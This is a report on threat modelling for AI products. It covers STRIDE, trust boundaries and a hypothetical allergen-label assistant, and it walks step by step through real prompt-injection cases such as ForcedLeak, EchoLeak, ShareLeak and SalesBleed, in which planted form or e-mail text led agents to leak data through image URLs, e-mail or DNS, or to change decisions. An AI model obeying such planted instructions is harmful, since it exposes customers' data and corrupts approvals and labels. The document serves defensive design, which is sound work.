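# Threat modelling for AI products: manipulation of the product, risks from AI coding tools, and failures that spread

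## Threat modelling and the three levels of an AI product

Threat modelling means working out how a system could fail, or how someone could attack it, while there is still time to change the design. The resulting threat model is a structured account of what the system is, what could go wrong with it, what its makers will do about that, and whether the work was good enough. The practice developed around ordinary software, and much of that development took place at Microsoft from about 1999.

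Companies now put language models inside many of their products. A language model is a program that continues text. With the right software around it, it can answer customers, summarise records or write code. Such a product has all the weaknesses of ordinary software and some new ones. Strangers can manipulate it through the text it processes. AI tools often write part of its code and download more from the internet. Its errors can spread to other companies' systems and affect people who have never heard of the product.

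### The four questions

Most threat modelling today follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024), a team first asks "What are we working on?" and then "What can go wrong?" It next decides how to respond to each problem, and finally asks "Did we do a good job?" *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), a post on the blog of Shostack's own firm, Shostack + Friends, calls the four questions standard at organisations ranging from Anthropic and Google to the US Food and Drug Administration.

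Many teams open with "What are we building?" instead. Shostack thinks this is a mistake because it leads them to analyse the whole product, including parts they finished long ago, where changes cost the most. Asking "What are we working on?" keeps their attention on the part that is changing this week, and the answer is often just a sketch on a whiteboard.

The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately open-ended, so an executive and a programmer can both answer it in their own terms without first agreeing on what counts as a threat. They can then respond to each risk they list in one of four ways: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. For example, if a sign-up page asks for a photo of the customer's passport, the company could encrypt the photos (mitigation), pay a specialist firm to hold them (transfer), or stop asking for them if nobody ever looks at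 them again (elimination).

The closing question began as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether the team had found threats and filed them as work to do. Shostack later widened it to cover whether the exercise was worth the time. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, prefer the wording "a good enough job". That wording suits beginners, though Shostack points out that "good enough" is hard to assess. According to the manifesto, anyone who cares about a system's safety can do threat modelling, not only gifted specialists.

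### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

The usual sketch is a data flow diagram, a technique from the 1970s to which security engineers later added the trust boundary. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Data Flow Diagrams 3.0* gives rules for drawing one with five symbols. To draw an online grocer, an analyst uses a rectangle for each thing outside the grocer's control, such as the customer and the card company. A rounded rectangle stands for each running program, here only the web server, and a pair of parallel lines stands for stored data, here the order database. Arrows join the shapes, each labelled with what moves along it, such as an order, a card number or a receipt.

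The analyst then draws the trust boundaries as dashed boxes. A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. One lies between the customer's browser and the grocer's server, because anyone could be sending the requests. Another surrounds the pages that only administrators may open. Microsoft's training page *Trust boundary* adds connections to third-party services and warns that attackers target trust boundaries most. Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* says that every flow crossing a boundary needs checks on who sent it (authentication), whether they are allowed to (authorisation) and whether the content is what it should be (validation).

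Real diagrams are bigger than the grocer's, but still manageable. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a field study of three threat-modelling methods, describes a diagram drawn for a small company whose system reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports for them. It had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Only 3 of the 10 processes used a language model, so most of the system was ordinary software with the usual weaknesses.

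Trust boundaries are also what people most easily leave out. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) recalls a student who called a diagram by a language model "pretty good" when it had no trust boundaries, although the class had already discussed why they matter.

### The six STRIDE categories

After drawing a diagram, a team still has to think of threats. Microsoft used to ask its engineers to brainstorm, but found that they did much better with some structure. It gave them STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat. The definitions in the table follow Microsoft's, and the security properties come from a Microsoft teaching chart.

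| Threat | Meaning | Property it breaks | Example at an online grocer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | A thief logs in with a customer's stolen password |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Integrity | An intruder edits prices in the database |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | Non-repudiation | A customer denies receiving a delivery, and the grocer has no signature |
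| Information disclosure | Showing information to people who should not see it | Confidentiality | One customer opens another's order history |
| Denial of service | Making a service unavailable to its real users | Availability | A flood of fake requests takes the site down |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one's account should not have | Authorisation | An ordinary customer gets into the administrators' pages |

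The analyst applies the list to each element in the diagram, though not every threat applies to every type of element. A teaching sheet from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, reproduces the matching of threats to elements from Shostack's 2014 textbook: a process is open to all six threats, an external entity only to spoofing and repudiation, and a data flow to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. A data store is open to the same three threats as a data flow, and possibly to repudiation.

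STRIDE is easy to learn, but Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite earlier research in which analysts found it fairly slow to apply and still missed threats.

### What a language model receives

A language model receives instructions and data as one stream, whereas an ordinary program keeps them apart. *Chat templates*, a developer guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, describes how this works in a chat application. The application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the developer's standing directions, "user" for what the person types, and "assistant" for the model's replies. Software then flattens the list into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and usually inserts special tokens to mark where each role's text begins. The model writes its reply by continuing this sequence.

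The roles are therefore only a convention that the model has learned. If the application omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it. Similarly, the mechanism itself doesn't prevent a model from acting on a sentence in the wrong part of the sequence.

The person at the keyboard often writes only a small part of this input. Three researchers at Intel, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, list what else an application may put there:

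- the earlier conversation;
- the system prompt (the developer's directions) and any documents the application has looked up;
- descriptions of the tools the model can use;
- the results those tools return.

They also note that an attacker who fully controls one component, such as a tool's description, can add to the input as a whole but cannot read it or rewrite the rest. This matters for defence because adding to the input may be enough to manipulate the language model.

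The looked-up documents usually arrive through retrieval, which means fetching them from a store and adding them to the model's input so that it can answer from them. *AI Security Overview*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, divides this process into five stages. The system collects source documents, cuts them into chunks and indexes them, fetches the chunks that best match a question, inserts those chunks into the input, and generates an answer. OWASP gives each stage its own trust boundary. Someone who can edit a wiki page collected in the first stage could get text into the model's input in the fourth, perhaps months later.

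A tool is a function that the application lets the model call, such as looking up an order or sending an e-mail. The model requests a tool by producing text in an agreed form. The application then runs the function and appends the result to the input, and the model continues from there. Software that repeats this cycle makes the model an agent, which is a language model that can call tools and take actions over several steps. OWASP treats being agentic as a matter of degree, from a camera that opens a door when it recognises a face to agents that plan, loop and act with no human involved. Each cycle can bring in more outside text, and when several agents work together, one agent's output becomes part of another's input.

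### Why AI changes the exercise

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* gives three reasons why threat modelling has to adapt to AI systems. One is that outputs vary. The same input can produce different results on different runs, and models do worse in some languages and dialects than in others. Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence, and the analyst has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare and severe failures. OWASP also notes that a small change to the model, the prompt or a retrieval source can invalidate earlier test results.

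Microsoft's next reason is that models are biased towards following instructions. Developers train them to be helpful and compliant, and their input mixes data with instructions by default. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text from an outsider works as a command. The form that matters most for products is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. At the online grocer, a customer's delivery note used to be just text to print on a slip. If the grocer passes the same note to a model that can issue refunds, the note crosses a trust boundary that was not in the old diagram. Microsoft therefore treats the assembly of the prompt as a security boundary. It also observes that AI systems tend to fail in the gaps between components, where people assume a control exists but nobody enforces it.

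The last reason is that tools and memory let failures compound. A person can ignore a wrong answer, but an agent may act on it, save it to memory and trigger another system that treats it as fact. Microsoft advises assuming that the model will sometimes misunderstand, and limiting the consequences. This means limiting a component's reach, which is everything it can affect after it fails or an attacker hijacks it and before something stops it. Microsoft also counts over-reliance as a threat, although it requires no attacker. It occurs when people accept wrong outputs because the design makes errors hard to spot.

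Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues consider STRIDE and related methods insufficient for the new risks. Shostack holds that ordinary data flow diagrams need no extension for language models, and he keeps STRIDE for the whole system. For the language-model parts, he adds a list of eight prompts for analysts, including prompt injection, hallucination (output at odds with the facts) and over-reliance. These positions are fairly close, since both keep the diagram and add threats to the list. Placing the boundaries looks like the harder problem. In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, written for Shostack's firm, Dandy defends the four questions but concedes that boundaries are fuzzier with language models and that prompts can get past traditional validation.

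### Three levels of threat

A full diagram and two checklists can produce a long list of threats. One way to organise the list is by where each threat enters and how far it spreads.

The product level covers threats that reach the finished product through the data and messages it reads. Here the analyst asks what an outsider could make the product do by writing something that ends up in its input.

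Development-level threats enter while developers are building the product, through AI coding tools and what those tools fetch, write or run. The main tool is the coding agent, which reads, writes and runs software on a developer's behalf. It seldom writes everything from scratch, because modern software relies on dependencies, pieces of outside software that a product needs to run. Developers usually download these as packages from public registries, online libraries to which almost anyone can upload. At this level, the team asks what its own tools have brought in and who checked it.

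The ecosystem level covers failures that spread beyond the product to other systems, users, physical processes and legal duties. The analyst asks who else a failure would reach and what would stop it from spreading.

This report gives coding tools their own level. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) argues that they should be treated separately because they have grown from autocomplete into agents that move through a code base, edit files and run tests. They also run on developers' machines. *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, an article in a series by technologists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes these machines as a long-standing weak point, since developers hold elevated privileges and bring many outside components straight into live systems. A diagram in *AI Threats*, a book chapter from No Starch Press, marks the experimental environment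 as low in trust and the live one as higher, with a critical boundary between them. A coding agent works on the less trusted side, and its output is meant to cross into the live environment.

This three-way division is a convenient way to organise the analysis, and no published standard prescribes it. The closest scheme is the threat map in OWASP's overview, which separates development-time threats, input threats and other threats to the running system. But "development" there means preparing data and training or obtaining the model, so a bad package in the surrounding application fits poorly. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sorts 19 attacker objectives into manipulation, data-related threats, and downstream threats and impact, with no group for coding tools. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* does treat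 AI for software development as a separate category, alongside AI for business value, offence and defence. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* uses a finer scheme of seven layers, from the underlying model to the ecosystem around it.

Three levels are easier to remember than seven layers, but the levels overlap. For example, when several companies share a database, false data in it is a threat to each company at the product level and to all of them together at the ecosystem level.

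### An example: the allergen-label assistant

One hypothetical product is an assistant that reads suppliers' ingredient records and drafts allergen labels for a food manufacturer. A manufacturer could realistically need this. The FSA Science Council, which advises Britain's food regulator, describes the data behind food safety and labelling as "highly distributed, heterogeneous, and often unstructured", and language models are good at putting such data into a standard form.

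Each supplier fills in a web form for every ingredient it sells. The form consists of data fields, which are slots whose contents the product may later pass to a model. Some are tick-boxes, one per allergen, and others take free text, such as a description and handling notes. The form saves the record in the manufacturer's own store. When a recipe changes, the application fetches the records for its ingredients and looks up each ingredient in an allergen database that several food companies share and can all add to. It puts this material into the model's input along with the developers' instructions. The model works as an agent, which means it can query the manufacturer's store and the shared database again and save a draft label. An employee of the manufacturer compares the draft with the records and approves or rejects it. Approved text goes to the printers on the packaging line and, as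 an electronic feed, to retailers, who show it on their websites. The application also adds the approved allergen entries to the shared database. A small team of developers maintains the application with a coding agent, which edits the code, downloads packages from a public registry, runs tests and prepares new versions for release.

An analyst would draw dashed lines where supplier text enters the record store, where shared entries enter the model's input, where packages reach a developer's machine, where new code goes live, and where labels leave the company. Validation works better at some of these lines than at others. Software can easily check that a tick-box on the supplier form holds yes or no, but it has no comparable test for the handling notes, where any sentence is valid input.

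The human check comes late, between the draft and the printed pack. It protects customers only if the employee compares the draft with the suppliers' records, because a confidently worded draft can look right even when it is wrong. It covers only the labels, and the employee never sees the software packages that the coding agent installed.

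## Prompt injection through data fields

The easiest way to get an indirect prompt injection into the allergen-label assistant is through the handling notes box on the supplier's form. An attacker who can write in a box like this may not need an account with the company and may never see the model's reply.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when demonstrations typically involved a person typing into a chat window. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the indirect form, in which someone can instruct a model remotely by writing a web page or e-mail that an application fetches for it. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open.

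### Why the cure for SQL injection does not work here

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. SQL is the language most programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program takes whatever a visitor types into a search box and pastes it into a query. A visitor who knows the right punctuation can then end the search term early and add a command, which the database runs. Attackers have used this method to copy and alter whole databases through ordinary web forms since the 1990s.

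SQL injection has a proper fix, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a query with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database has parsed the command before it fills in the blank, so the text can only be a value. If a visitor types "delete all customers" into a name search, the database searches for somebody with that name.

A prompt has no equivalent of the blank in a parameterised query. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes this argument for the agency in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database handles commands and values differently, but a language model receives both in a single stream. Developers can train the model to favour the system prompt, put tags around outside text, or run a detector over that text first. In David C's view, all of these try to add a distinction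 between commands and values to a technology that does not have one. They make an attack less likely to work, but they can't rule it out as a parameterised query does, and the NCSC expects that nothing may ever be able to.

Honest records are full of instructions, which makes the problem harder. One supplier's note might say to keep an ingredient below 5°C, which is meant for a warehouse. Another's might say that the label must declare milk, which is meant for whoever writes the label, so the assistant should act on it. Telling the model to ignore every instruction in the data would therefore break the product. Whether a sentence is an attack depends on who wrote it and what that person has the right to decide, and often neither is clear from the wording. Blocking known attack phrases doesn't help much because, as David C observes, they can be rephrased in endless ways.

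David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. An analyst who takes this view plans for what an attacker could do by operating the model's tools directly. If the business could not tolerate the resulting harm, David C thinks a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. Otherwise, safety depends on limiting what the model can do after an injection succeeds, which the next section covers.

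SQL injection also looked hopeless for a while. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the first descriptions, and are now rare because better defaults spread a fix that already worked. Prompt injection has no such fix, and companies are adding models to their products anyway.

### ForcedLeak step by step

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Many Salesforce customers also use a feature called Web-to-Lead, a public form on which potential customers, or "leads", can leave their details. What they type goes straight into the company's database. In July 2025 the security company Noma found that a stranger could use this form to steal from the database. Noma Labs' *ForcedLeak* (2025) describes the attack, which works as follows:

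1. The stranger fills in the form. The name, company and e-mail fields hold only 40 to 80 characters each, but the Description field holds 42,000. Noma's researchers used it for a numbered list of questions, much as a real customer might.
2. The record sits in the database until an employee gets to it. In Noma's test, the employee asked the agent to check this lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an e-mail with the results.
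3. The agent fetches the record, so the Description joins the employee's request in the model's input. The model treats the planted questions as part of its task. One of them asks for the e-mail addresses of the company's other leads, which the agent has permission to look up.
4. The last item on the list asks for an image at the end of the reply. The image's web address has a gap in it, and the model fills this gap with the e-mail addresses it has just collected.
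5. Software displaying the reply tries to load the image. To do so, it sends the full web address, stolen data included, to the server that the address names. The attacker reads the data in that server's log. There doesn't have to be a picture.

Salesforce's content security policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load images, should have blocked the fifth step, because an attacker's server would not normally be on the list. But one of the listed domains had expired, so Noma bought it for $5 and received the data there.

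The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's usual severity scale. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on 28 July and published its findings on 25 September. Between those dates, Salesforce took back the expired domain and began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output. Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk* dates that enforcement to 8 September.

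Noma's test is good evidence that the whole chain worked on a real product. It is weaker evidence of how often the attack would work, because Noma wrote both the attack and the employee's request, and gives no success rate. An agent told to answer a lead's questions is more likely to follow instructions planted among them. Still, a busy salesperson could easily type such a request, and the planted text can remain in the lead's record for months until someone does. Noma therefore advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious submissions.

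Salesforce's two fixes addressed how data could leave the system. They did not stop the agent from treating a form field as instructions, and other researchers soon found different ways to get data out.

### The same weakness with other exits

An earlier attack, EchoLeak, needed even less help from the victim. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a worker's e-mails, files and chats. Aim Labs, another security research group, reported it in January 2025 to Microsoft, which had fixed it by June. The attacker only had to send an e-mail containing instructions for the model to put private data into a web address. Copilot could retrieve that e-mail while the user was asking about something else. According to Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, researchers had already found the basic trick in a dozen products, though the victim usually had to click a link.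 EchoLeak required no click, and it also got past a filter that Microsoft had built to catch prompt injections.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page in a vulnerability database, lists two severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 and 7.5. Small differences between the scores of these flaws are therefore weak evidence that one is more severe than another.

Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and some way to send data out. Every theft in this section depends on all three.

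In April 2026, the start-up Capsule Security published two more cases. One, ShareLeak, affected agents made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio that process form submissions in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists. The attacker entered text in a comments field, formatted to look like a message from the developer. The application joined this text directly to the agent's real instructions. In Capsule's test, the agent then collected customer data from connected lists and e-mailed it to the attacker through Outlook.

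VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that two safeguards failed in that test. Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still got out. The leak-detection software raised no alarm because the agent had permission to send e-mail through Outlook. Capsule had found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. VentureBeat describes a leak during Capsule's testing and reports no test of the patched product, although the news site Claw Times took the story to mean that the patch had failed.

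Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of ShareLeak, gives the flaw a score of 7.5 and classifies it as a failure to neutralise "special elements used in a command". That category fits SQL, where a programmer can list the characters that need care, but no such list exists for English. The label therefore encourages developers to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, which the NCSC warns against.

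PipeLeak, Capsule's other case, also attacked Agentforce through its public lead form. Limiting the agent to trusted web addresses didn't stop the attack, because the agent e-mailed the customer records with a tool it was allowed to use. Capsule found no limit on how many records it would send, and the employee who had set it off saw no sign of a leak. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Salesforce at first called the problem "configuration-specific" and pointed out that customers could require a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, answered that an agent whose every step needs approval is "just a human clicking through the agent's actions". Salesforce later fixed the scenario Capsule had described and, according to Claw Times, made human confirmation the default for e-mail actions. That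 seems a reasonable compromise, since e-mailing strangers is a small part of a sales agent's work and the part where a mistake does the most harm.

The same form turned up a third time in September 2026, in an attack that Zenity Labs named SalesBleed. This attack bypassed the trusted-address control itself, as Poireault (2026) explains in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. It used the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. Before a computer can contact a website, it has to look up the site's name, and the lookup can reach a server run by the name's owner. If the name contains stolen data, the lookup alone delivers the data to that server. Salesforce finished its repair on 18 August.

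Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that begin with an e-mail. The attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have blocked outgoing traffic. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the three repairs ran from 17 September to 15 November.

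| Case | Product | Where the planted text went in | How the data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (2025) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | E-mail | Web address, with no click |
| ForcedLeak (2025) | Salesforce Agentforce | Description field of a web form | Image request to an expired but trusted domain |
| ShareLeak (2026) | Microsoft Copilot Studio | Comments field of a SharePoint form | E-mail through Outlook |
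| PipeLeak (2026) | Salesforce Agentforce | Public lead form | E-mail through the agent's own tool |
| SalesBleed (2026) | Salesforce Agentforce | Web-to-Lead form | DNS lookup |
| ReLeak (2026) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | E-mail | Image address, file link or sandboxed code |

Researchers found all six, and there is little evidence that criminals used them. Cato, the company behind ReLeak, knows of no real attacks, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of ShareLeak in January 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because a theft the victim can't see could easily go unreported. The table's last column is discouraging for threat modelling because it shows researchers repeatedly finding new ways to get data out after two large companies with capable security teams had blocked earlier ones.

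Allowing only well-known domains doesn't reliably prevent data theft either. The e-mail assistant Superhuman could load images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how a planted e-mail made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of private messages to the attacker's form. Unlike the trusted domain in ForcedLeak, Google's had not changed hands, but anyone could store data there.

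### Changing a decision instead of stealing data

Defenders can try to stop data theft by blocking the channels an attacker could use to send the data out. This doesn't stop an attacker who only wants to change a score, approval or label, because the product delivers the changed result through its normal output to the people waiting for it.

David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application. If this works, no private data moves and the logs show an ordinary approval. The attack lacks two parts of Willison's trifecta, access to private data and external communication, which are the two that security teams best know how to monitor.

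The people with a motive to attack are also different. Most businesses would not steal a customer database, which is plainly a crime, but nudging somebody else's AI in their own favour looks more like marketing. Microsoft found over 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries that could bias what AI assistants recommend, and noted that free tools make the technique trivial to use. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief asks an assistant to compare cloud providers and gets a strong recommendation for one of them, with no sign that anyone has interfered. Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many succeeded. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

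A changed decision can also cost money directly. In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the security company Tenable used a simple prompt injection to make an AI travel agent book a trip for $0. Tenable's testers typed their instructions into the chat, so this was a direct injection. But the attack depended on the agent's ability to change a price, and instructions in a data field could exploit the same ability.

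This second aim is more worrying for the allergen-label assistant. Stealing data would be difficult because the model has no e-mail tool, but if the page where the employee reviews drafts loads images from the web, data could leave the same way as in ForcedLeak. A false label is much easier to produce. Suppose a supplier's production line handles sesame, and the supplier doesn't want to lose the contract over it. The supplier could write in a handling note that the warning in the record is out of date and should be left off. Blocking outgoing traffic would not prevent this. The employee might catch the omission by comparing the draft with the tick-boxes, or might read the same note and believe it.

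The last possibility is on the border between prompt injection and ordinary lying. A false note such as "this product contains no sesame" is not an instruction, and it could mislead a person as easily as a model. False records like this come up again under data poisoning.

### Which fields carry the risk

A field is dangerous when an outsider can write to it, the model later reads it, and software cannot distinguish good values from bad ones. Fields differ most on the last condition.

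| Type of field | What an attacker can put there | Injection risk |
|---|---|---|
| Long free text, such as descriptions, comments and notes | Detailed instructions in several steps | High |
| Uploaded documents and their metadata, such as title, author and keywords | Instructions that a person opening the file may never see | High |
| Images | Writing inside the picture, if the model or a text-recognition program reads it | High |
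| Short free text, such as a name or company | A brief instruction, or a fragment of a longer one | Moderate |
| Numbers, dates, tick-boxes and fixed lists | Only a permitted value, provided that the server checks | Low |

Free text is risky because any sentence is valid input. Metadata and images are also risky because people and models may see different things in them. A reviewer who opens a PDF certificate sees a stamped page, but the model may also receive the file's title, its keywords and any white text on a white background, all in the same plain form as the visible text. Titles and descriptions in calendar invitations carry risk too, and researchers have used them to operate smart home devices. Coding agents face the same risk from comments and documentation in the software they read.

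Noma dismissed the short fields on the Salesforce form as "too limited", which was fair for an attack with several steps. But an order to approve something fits easily into 40 characters, so a short field can be enough for an attacker who only wants to change a decision. An attacker can also split a longer instruction across several short fields if the application pastes them into the input one after another. A length limit is therefore at most a nuisance to an attacker.

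Numbers and fixed lists are much safer than free text because ordinary software can reject a bad value before the model sees it. That check has to run on the server, since an attacker can bypass a drop-down menu in the browser and send the server any text. The check blocks injected instructions, but it can't detect a valid value that is false, such as a supplier ticking "no" for sesame when the product contains it.

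The team behind the label assistant could, with little effort, replace part of the handling notes with fixed choices, such as storage temperatures. It could also keep the remaining free text away from the model unless a label needs it, since the model can't follow instructions injected into a field it never reads.

### How often injections succeed

A vendor might report that its model resists 99% of injection attempts. Whether this is good depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt works, and suppose that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one works is therefore:

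1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That chance first exceeds 50% at the 69th attempt.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A public web form may accept a thousand submissions in an afternoon, so making the model ten times more resistant helps less than it seems to. The same is true when an attacker sends one submission to each of a hundred companies and doesn't care which one is compromised.

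Real attempts are not independent, however, and figures Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 show how much this matters. Gray Swan, a security start-up, had tested several models against a set of deliberately strong injection attacks and measured how often the attacker succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
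| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Anthropic published this comparison, and its own model won. All three models have since had successors, so these are not rates for the models of late 2026. SalesBleed and ReLeak show that injections were still getting through in major products in 2026, but neither gives a rate. The older figures are more useful for showing how risk grows with repeated attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 38% after 10 attempts, close to the measured 33.6%. After 100 attempts it predicts 99%, but the measured figure was only 63%.

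The likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard targets. Suppose attacks always fail on half of a product's tasks and succeed 2% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, so the formula predicts that an attacker will succeed on about 63% of tasks after 100 attempts on each. The actual figure is about 43%, because repeated attempts don't help on the resistant half. An analyst can use the formula for a first estimate, but should measure repeated attempts on each of the product's tasks before relying on the result.

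Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because attackers learn from failures. They can often practise in private. If the target runs on a widely sold platform, an attacker can sign up for it, build a similar agent and refine the wording there before sending the real target a single submission. A product that a company has built for itself, like the label assistant, is harder to copy, so attackers have to do more of their practice on the live system. That practice may leave traces, such as tool calls that fail or request records unrelated to the task. David C recommends logging these calls because they can expose an attacker who is still experimenting.

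## Designs that limit what an injected instruction can do

In its 2026 guidance, OWASP tells developers to expect that an attacker will eventually get an instruction past the model. On 4 August it published a new edition of its list of the ten biggest risks for language-model applications, again ranking prompt injection first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP advises developers to constrain what the model may do and what its output may reach. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, rose from sixth to third on the list.

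OWASP (2026) quotes the list's founder, Steve Wilson, calling for "enforceable controls" on what these systems can access, decide and do. A control is enforceable in this sense when ordinary software applies it no matter what the model writes. If the online grocer's refund tool rejects any amount above £20, an instruction injected through a delivery note cannot trigger a £500 refund. It might still trigger many £20 refunds unless the tool also limits their number.

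### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Nobody knows how to make a model ignore injected instructions every time. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) therefore advises against ever letting one agent combine private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out.

Of the capabilities an attacker needs to steal data, the ability to send it out is usually the easiest to remove without making a product much less useful. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Willison approves of it because fixed rules block the requests, so clever wording makes no difference. OpenAI concedes that planted text can still make an answer wrong.

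Such rules must not leave gaps. Anthropic's Claude could open only web addresses that the user had entered or that a search had returned, which should have stopped it from putting stolen data into an address it had made up. But the rule made an exception for links on pages Claude had already opened. Ayush Paul exploited this exception with a site that offered a link for each letter of the alphabet. By following the links one by one, Claude spelled out the user's name to the site's owner. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

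Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, which normally means a person approves its actions. Teams can also split the work between sessions. In an example from *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), one session examines a company's code and writes down a research question. A separate session with web access but no private data looks for the answer, and a person reads each document before passing it on.

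"Change state" makes Meta's rule broader than the trifecta, because it covers an attacker who wants a false approval or a false label and has no interest in stealing data. For the allergen-label assistant, the two rules give this picture:

| Property | Where the assistant has it | Can the team remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Handling notes, entries in the shared database | No, because reading them is the job |
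| Private data or sensitive systems | Recipes, suppliers' records, the store of labels | Only in part |
| Sending data out | Images on the review page, searches of the shared database | Mostly |
| Changing state | Saving drafts that can become labels | No, but an employee can approve each draft |

The team can block most of the routes by which data could leave. The review page can show drafts as plain text and load no images. The application can accept only ingredient codes as search terms, so that the model can't put a recipe into a query. These changes break the trifecta, but an injected instruction can still produce a false label without it. The assistant still has all three properties in Meta's rule, and it complies only because an employee approves each draft. Meta warns that such a design can fail if the user confirms without checking.

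The rule also depends on what a team counts as a sensitive system. For example, an agent might read public web pages and write to the shared allergen database. It holds no secrets, so a hurried team might count only two properties, even though a false entry could reach every company that uses the database.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. All six achieve this by limiting what the agent can do.

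The action selector is the most restrictive of these designs. The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer-service bot built this way could send customers a link to their last order, but it couldn't read the order and answer a question about it.

The plan-then-execute design is less restrictive. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The model first writes down two steps, reading the calendar and e-mailing a named address. The software opens the calendar only after the plan is written, so an instruction in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the address, though it can still change what the e-mail says.

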